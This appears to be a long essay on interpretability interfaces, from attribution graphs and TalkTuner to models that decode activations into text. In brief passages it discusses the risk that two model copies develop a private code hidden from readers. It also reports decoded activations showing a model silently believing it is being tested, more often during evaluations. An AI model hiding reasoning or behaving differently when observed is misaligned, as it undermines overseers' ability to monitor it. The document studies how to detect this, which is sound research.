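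The idea that weak results in user studies discouraged the researchers has the least support. Neither Bricken and colleagues nor Saphra and Wiegreffe give this as a reason. Olah has said that he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which faced growing scepticism at the time. So critical experiments did influence the field's direction, but they tested saliency maps, a different method. Olah also kept using the old images as evidence after the user studies appeared.

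### The figures that remained

In a short 2024 essay, *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability is too young a science to rely mainly on summary statistics. A single number is useful for deciding between two known hypotheses, but researchers in a new field don't yet know which hypotheses to consider. In one example from their own group, a change to autoencoder training looked promising in the statistics until somebody inspected the features.

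This makes the display a scientific instrument. Olah and Jermyn write that handling so much data without reducing it to summary statistics is "almost impossible without custom and often interactive interfaces". They compare interpretability researchers to early chemists, who often blew their own glassware. This is strong evidence that the group was still interested in interfaces, and the articles themselves add to it. *Towards Monosemanticity* has a searchable page for every feature, a view of whole texts and an interactive map. It also prints comments from outside researchers, following an experiment in Distill. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, readers can click on a feature's number to see a larger, random sample of its activations.

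The figures also serve a different purpose, which is to let readers check claims. Bricken and colleagues repeatedly invite readers to do this by browsing the features, for example in random order to avoid hand-picked examples. A sceptical researcher can do a lot with such a page, but someone who does not know what a logit is would struggle with it, and the article includes no test of whether such a person could learn.

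Olah and Jermyn propose a different test, the signal of structure, for whether a qualitative finding is real. If a pattern is too complex to be noise and cannot come from the measuring method or any other source, it must reflect something in the object under study. Their examples include the first drawings of cells, DeepDream images and the weights between curve detectors. They exclude some saliency maps because their structure may come from the input photograph.

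The test can establish that a pattern is there, but a person may still misread it. For example, the misleading doughnut pictures that Geirhos and colleagues produced reflected a real part of the network. Olah and Jermyn accept that people can argue about what a pattern means, and warn that researchers easily fool themselves with qualitative work.

The essay recommends Bret Victor's talk *Media for Thinking the Unthinkable* to readers unfamiliar with the link between interfaces and research. Victor had asked in 2017 whether the users of an interface end up understanding more. In the essay, the interpretability researchers who build the interfaces are the ones who need to understand more.

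## 2024 to 2026: Who interpretability interfaces serve, and what was lost

Anthropic's feature pages of 2023 and 2024 mainly served the researchers who built them. Anthropic has since built a more elaborate display that connects features to one another. A team at Harvard has designed a display for people who only want to chat with a model. Several groups have trained AI systems to read activations and describe them in words.

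### An attribution graph for one sentence

A page about one feature shows what activates it and how it affects the next token, but not which other features it works with. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) shows these interactions in a display called an attribution graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. Olah and Carter co-wrote both articles.

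One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or has memorized the answer.

Many of the model's own neurons are polysemantic and would make poor nodes for a graph, so the researchers trained a replacement for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has many features (30 million here), only a few hundred of which are active on a typical token. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, rather than reconstructing the layer's activations as an autoencoder does, so its features replace the layer's computation.

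The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the features active on each token, the candidates for the next token, and errors, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. An edge from node s to node t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the weight between the two nodes on this prompt. With invented numbers, a Texas feature that fires at 4 and has a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature contributes 2. If a feature for capitals contributes another 1.5, the two supply 3.5 between them. A feature's incoming edges always add up to the total that determines whether it fires and how strongly.

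Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes the nodes and edges that influence the answer least. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt at four settings. Completeness here measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens still in the graph:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
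| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The user points at a node to see passages that activate its feature, and follows the strongest edges back from the answer. A graph of 55 nodes is still hard to take in, so the researchers group nodes that play the same role into "supernodes". In a graph for the made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for producing the acronym DAG, so the researchers merge the three into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

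The finished diagram for the Dallas prompt has a few boxes. "Dallas" leads to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to promote "say Austin". "Dallas" also leads directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use both routes at once.

Because people had chosen those boxes and their labels, the researchers fixed the groups first and then tested them by changing features in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

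The changed answers are the best evidence because, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, the intervention method forces some of the effects on features inside the model to agree with the graph. They also report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The channel diagram of 2018, seven years on

The attribution graph closely resembles the channel display in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, where the user could click from one channel to those that contributed to it:

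| | Channel display, 2018 | Attribution graph, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A channel, summed over the whole image | A learned feature on one token |
| What identifies it | A feature image | Passages of text and a short label |
| Strength of a connection | Activation times gradient | Activation times weight |
| Making it smaller | Keep the largest | Prune, then group by hand |
| Test of the result | None | Change features and compare |

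The two rules for the strength of a connection are nearly the same calculation, but the older one is only an approximation, because each ReLU between two channels can distort it. The graph's rule is exact because the transcoder's features replace the non-linear MLP layers and the researchers hold fixed how much each attention head attends to each token.

The graph describes the replacement model exactly, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the replacement works the way the original does. In tests on a smaller model, the largest transcoder chose the same next token as the original on only half of the prompts. Error nodes make up the difference for each prompt, so the outputs match, but the mechanisms may still differ. Ameisen and colleagues also removed single features from the original model and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation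 was 0.72, which makes the graph a useful guide to what to test, but the predictions were much less accurate for features many layers later.

Both displays are poor at showing what kept a feature inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan omits the "can't answer" features because, by default, it includes only active ones. The researchers found the suppression by comparing this question with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

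Holding the attention patterns fixed also leaves a gap in the explanation. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It does not explain why the model attended to that word. The much simpler work on induction heads had explained this in 2021.

### The public version

Anthropic released the tools as open source and posted graphs that its own researchers had not yet analysed, inviting the public to look for circuits in them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the library, *circuit-tracer*, which combines steps that previously required several complicated tools. According to its documentation, the library uses the browser display from the original articles.

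People can make graphs without running any code on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts interpretability tools. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations reviewed the method. By then, several teams had also rebuilt the method independently. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the Dallas prompt again activated Texas features on the way to "Austin", alongside a shortcut. It is reassuring about the method that different people obtained a similar graph from a different model.

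The reviewers compare a graph to an "execution trace", a record of what a program did in one run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how the model adds numbers in general. The reviewers also suspect that transcoders break up smooth structures. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry, but the graphs show separate features for particular combinations of digits.

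In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced graphs on the site that include attention, for one small model with 1.7 billion weights. Triangles mark the new nodes, and a panel lists the pairs of features that made one token attend to another. This addresses the gap in the Aunt Sally example, though so far only for that model.

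### A dashboard for the person in the conversation

Chatbots adapt their answers to the user, often without any visible sign. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a display that lets people see and change what a chatbot has inferred about them. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg advised the project.

The team worked with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model, and chose four attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They could not find real conversations with suitable labels, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a given attribute. After each one they added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and recorded the model's activations x at the last token. For each category, such as "older adult", they then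 fitted a list of weights θ so that

p = σ(θ · x)

is close to 1 when the user belongs to the category and close to 0 otherwise. This is called a linear probe. On conversations the probes had not seen, the best ones were right 94 to 98% of the time.

To change the model's inference, the team added a multiple of a direction v to the activations x, giving x + Nv, much as the font tool of 2017 added a bolding vector. They compared the reading probes with a second set trained on the end of the user's last message. With the reading probes' directions, the answers changed as intended for 80 to 93% of the questions, depending on the attribute. With the second set, the range was 93 to 100%, so the team used it for the controls. The interface therefore uses one direction to read an attribute and another to change it, although the user sees a single bar.

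The bar sits beside an ordinary chat window and shows the most likely category for each attribute, with a percentage. Clicking an arrow pins the value, and the chatbot generates a new answer. In one test, the model had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the team set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it responded that no direct flights were available.

Nineteen people took part in the user study. Each asked for advice on a trip, an exercise plan and an outfit for a party. They used the plain chatbot for one task, the chatbot with the readings for another, and the chatbot with the readings and controls for the third. They thought aloud as they worked, then filled out questionnaires and gave a short interview.

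After six turns of conversation, the readings for age, gender and education matched what people had said about themselves 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, they were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). A reading that was wrong about the person could still explain the chatbot's behavior. One man's dashboard classified him as female, and the chatbot kept recommending dresses.

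Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and got only eight days after he lowered the setting for his socioeconomic status. Three noticed longer or more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Chen and colleagues had not expected the shortened trip, which is a good reason to let people outside the team try an interface. However, each discovery is based on a few answers in one conversation, and answers produced by forcing a setting, like those produced by clamping a feature, may not reflect normal use.

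The nineteen participants liked the dashboard. They rated their wish to see the readings 6.11 out of 7 and to use the controls 6.00, and were significantly more willing to use this version than the plain one. Five were uncomfortable seeing such inferences, and seven worried about privacy. Sixteen were students or researchers, so the ratings may not apply to other users.

The dashboard's effect on trust is less clearly good. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had classified them, but a chatbot that guesses someone's age correctly may still give them bad advice. The study did not test whether the dashboard helped people recognize bad advice in general.

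### Models that read activations

The dashboard's designers decide in advance which four things to look for, while a language model that reads activations can describe things nobody listed. *Towards Monosemanticity* had used Claude to label features from text examples, but the newer systems take the activations themselves as input.

*LatentQA* trains one language model to answer open-ended questions about the activations of another. The training requires activations paired with questions and correct answers, so it covers only cases where researchers already know what the activations contain. The model has to generalize to all other cases.

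Transluce, a research lab, avoids this by starting with a different task. Its paper *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder uses the list to predict what the model will do. Researchers can train the system on any amount of text because the model's actual behaviour supplies the right answer. They then train it further to answer users' questions. The decoder receives only the list, which a person can also read. The list shows the user all the information the decoder had, but not whether the decoder drew a sensible conclusion from it.

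Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use whole paragraphs instead of a list. One copy of the model turns an activation h into a text z, and another turns the text back into an activation. Training minimizes the difference between the two activations:

‖h − AR(z)‖², with z = AV(h),

where AV is the copy that writes and AR is the copy that reconstructs. The finished systems explain 60 to 80% of the variance. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of what one would get by always guessing the average activation.

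This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code, a risk related to the "cognitive steganography" of 2018. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guard against this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries, then penalizing the writer for drifting from that starting point.

The texts helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. Well before the model switched languages, the texts repeatedly mentioned that the user's first language was probably Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They could inspect that data directly, so the finding does not depend on the texts being accurate.

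A simpler tool produces words without a second model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers compute a matrix J that estimates how a small change there affects the model's last layer, averaged over later positions and a thousand prompts. For an activation h, the lens then gives

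softmax(W · norm(J · h)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and W turns the last layer into a score for every token. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

The article's viewer arranges the top words in a grid, with one cell for each token and layer. The user can pin a word to see its rank across the grid. When a prompt asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the model only counts, but the grid includes "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. The display adapts the activation grid of 2018, with words in place of feature images. It is largely unreadable in the first third of the layers, and the basic lens cannot show a concept that takes more than one token to write.

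### What a person still needs to see

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement for general readers, gives the reason for wanting explanations in prose. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs taught researchers a lot, but their outputs "don't speak for themselves". But fluent prose reads well even when it is wrong. For example, the explanation generated for a passage about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

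Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an explanation's general theme is usually right when its details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs on several neighbouring tokens. To use these findings, a reader needs to see the original passage and the explanations for neighbouring tokens side by side. The article's viewer opens an explanation when the reader clicks on a token, so the reader has to remember one explanation while looking at the next. A display that lined up the recurring claims would suit the method better.

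The reader also needs a way to test a claim. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet that it normally ends with "rabbit". The text decoded from its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in that text, made matching edits elsewhere, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Non-specialists can easily edit a sentence, and this could become a useful control in an interface. But the interface should also show the failures and odd results, since a user who saw only one successful rhyme would think the control was reliable.

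Readers cannot check some claims against the passage, such as the claim that the model believes a conversation is a test but doesn't say so. For these claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared many conversations. The texts mentioned tests more often for evaluations than for real use, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. A display for one conversation would leave out this evidence, which comes from comparing many.

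### Access for outsiders

Public access is the part of the Distill program that has survived best. OpenAI Microscope let anyone look up a neuron, and Neuronpedia lets anyone generate a graph, steer a small model or try the language autoencoders. Lin and colleagues write that a new tool or project often takes only "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". One contributor they mention, Michael Kenney, works in the physical sciences and applied a network analysis method from systems biology to attribution graphs.

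Outsiders can now examine less, however. InceptionV1 was an open model, so readers could repeat the group's experiments on the same network. With Claude, they can only browse the examples that Anthropic has published, and the graphs they make themselves come from much smaller models. The founders of Transluce argue that the decision whether a model is safe to release "must be a matter of public conversation", which is difficult when the public has tools but no access to the model they would need to examine.

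Users also need to know more to read the displays. Lindsey and colleagues say their interface takes time to learn, and they provide simplified diagrams for people who haven't learned it. Newcomers can watch a two-part video series called *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*, but they have to learn what transcoders and logits are. Apart from simple displays like TalkTuner, the artists and font designers of 2017 have nothing as easy to understand as the semantic dictionary's picture of floppy ears.

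### New representations

Most current displays consist of highlighted text, ranked words, and boxes with arrows. The Distill group had hoped for notations that would let people think new thoughts. Such notations have become rare, though Anthropic's study of addition includes a good one.

To find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, Ameisen and colleagues drew each feature as a 100 by 100 grid, with one cell for each pair of numbers below 100, adapting an idea from Nikankin and colleagues. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band. A feature that responds only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 appears as a regular pattern of dots. Within this small domain, the grid describes the feature completely. The researchers had concluded from text examples that the second kind of feature responded to any sum ending in 5, but the grid showed that this was wrong.

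Addition is more orderly than most subjects, and nobody has found a picture that works as well for a feature about, say, refusing a request. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues, has a section on human-computer interaction, so the field at least recognizes interface design as an open problem.

Benabdallah (2026), in *Interpretative Interfaces*, goes further and proposes treating interpretability as interaction design. She argues that explanations tend to end inquiry and leave authority with the system, whereas people understand things by handling them. She bases her design on the medieval book, whose margins gave readers room to comment and disagree. A reader picks a token, follows it through the layers of a language model, and attaches notes along the way. She is also developing a "swatchbook" of ways to draw the layers, including strata,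 constellations and translucent overlays, because each makes different things noticeable.

Benabdallah's project is the clearest recent revival of Carter and Nielsen's ideas, but it is at an early stage. Benabdallah has studied how scientists read with AI for two months and is building a prototype with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Workshops with users are still to come.

The central display also carries a known risk, because it would use a method such as UMAP to draw a token's path on a plane. "Activation Atlas" had already warned that it was unclear how its paths ran in the original space. Layers may also encode the same thing differently, which is why the Jacobian lens has a separate matrix for each. A bend in the path could therefore come from the drawing method or a change of encoding, and even a careful reader's note about it might describe neither the token nor its meaning. Benabdallah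 wants interfaces to draw attention to their own artificiality, but this would help only if readers could also find out which bends reflect a change in the token's meaning.

### Tests with users

No large experiment tested the new displays as earlier ones had tested feature images. Neither article on attribution graphs reports whether people outside the team can reach correct conclusions with the interface. The researchers instead check their finished hypotheses by changing features in the model and observing the output. These tests cannot show whether the display helped anyone find a hypothesis, or how many wrong ones it led to along the way.

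TalkTuner is an exception, but its study had only 19 people. Task-based evaluations now mostly use AI systems instead of people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated agents a model with a planted fault and asked them to find the cause. Agents with access to the text explanations did better than those without. But an agent can read thousands of explanations without getting tired, so its success is weak evidence of how well a person would do.

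*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, could help bring such tests back. It proposes judging interpretability by progress on measurable safety tasks rather than by how completely it reverse-engineers a model. In the terms of *Zoom In*, this is a move from the standard of natural science towards that of usefulness. The proposal does not necessarily favour interfaces, since a simple probe may do a task better than any display, but researchers would at least have to show how useful a display is compared with the alternatives.

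Lindsey, Ameisen, Nanda and colleagues suggest in their review that researchers measure how long it takes, with different tools, to get from first noticing a strange behaviour to finding the right explanation. Had someone done this for feature images in 2018, it would have answered the main objection to the later user studies, which is that they tested prediction rather than discovery.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the concept decoders, proposes building the test into the training. In the Transluce system, the encoder learns to write lists that help a decoder answer questions. If a person took the decoder's place, training would directly improve how well the lists help people. This would require an enormous number of human answers, so the essay suggests replacing the person with another language model. Zimmermann and colleagues' similarity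 model shows that such a substitute can work for choosing between photographs. But training against a substitute is riskier than measuring with one, because the system may learn to exploit the substitute's mistakes.

### Making things with a model's concepts

Carter and Nielsen wanted people to use a model's representations to design letters, and "Activation Atlas" described painting with a brush dipped in "tree". The technique survives as steering, but people now use it mainly to check and correct models. The California swap, the pinned gender setting and the edited rabbit each change a concept by hand to show that it affects the model's output.

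There are signs that people would welcome more interfaces of this kind. Eleven participants in the TalkTuner study found the dashboard enjoyable and wanted to use something like it again. Without being asked, five compared the controls with writing prompts and preferred the controls because they were simpler. One objected strongly to repeatedly typing "a super long prompt" with all their details.

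That preference concerns four settings that a prompt could also describe. The more ambitious promise was control over qualities that are hard to put into words. Most tools of 2026 label every concept with a word or sentence, which makes concepts easy to find but favours those that are already easy to name. Poor results are another obstacle. In the couplet, the edit sometimes produced lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and a writer who wanted a mouse would do better to ask for one in the prompt.

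### Overviews of a whole model

The activation atlas gave an incomplete but memorable picture of what a whole layer represented. In language models, maps of the features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature cover only small neighbourhoods, and an attribution graph covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues still call a complete wiring diagram, valid for every input, the "North Star" of the work, and say their graphs fall short of it.

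They tried to build one from the transcoder's weights. The trouble is that millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. The researchers therefore multiplied each weight V between an earlier feature i and a later feature j by a measure of how often they occur together:

V · E[aᵢ aⱼ] / E[aⱼ],

where a is an activation and E is the average over many texts. If V is 5 but the two are never active together, the result is 0 and the false connection disappears. If V is 1 and feature i fires at 2 whenever j fires, the result is 2. But suppose V is −5 and feature i silences j every time. The two are again never active together, so the result is 0, and the diagram loses a connection that matters. The method made many connections easier to interpret, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of the wider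 diagram hard to understand.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that this difficulty may be permanent, because it may be impossible to compress a model with billions of weights into an explanation small enough for a person to grasp. If so, better interfaces would not help, since any display people could understand would leave out something essential.

Anthropic's researchers found similar evidence. They collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Larger transcoders, which capture more of the model, split such concepts into even narrower features, so greater accuracy made the explanation longer.

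The argument is strongest against trying to explain a model completely, but a partial explanation can still be useful. People use city maps without knowing every building, and the Dallas diagram predicted the effect of swapping Texas for California although it left out most of what the model was doing. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* instead proposes letting an AI assistant understand the model as fully as possible and give people only the parts they ask about. That would preserve a kind of overview, but within an assistant that people could not survey either.

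A true overview is still possible for a narrow enough subject. Ameisen and colleagues published an interactive map of the 2,931 features that matter for adding two-digit numbers in their smaller model, and the weights between them. Most of the connections make sense because each feature has a picture that shows everything it does in that domain. When they labelled addition features from text examples alone, they made many mistakes, and they expect to do far worse with features that represent fine gradations of refusal.
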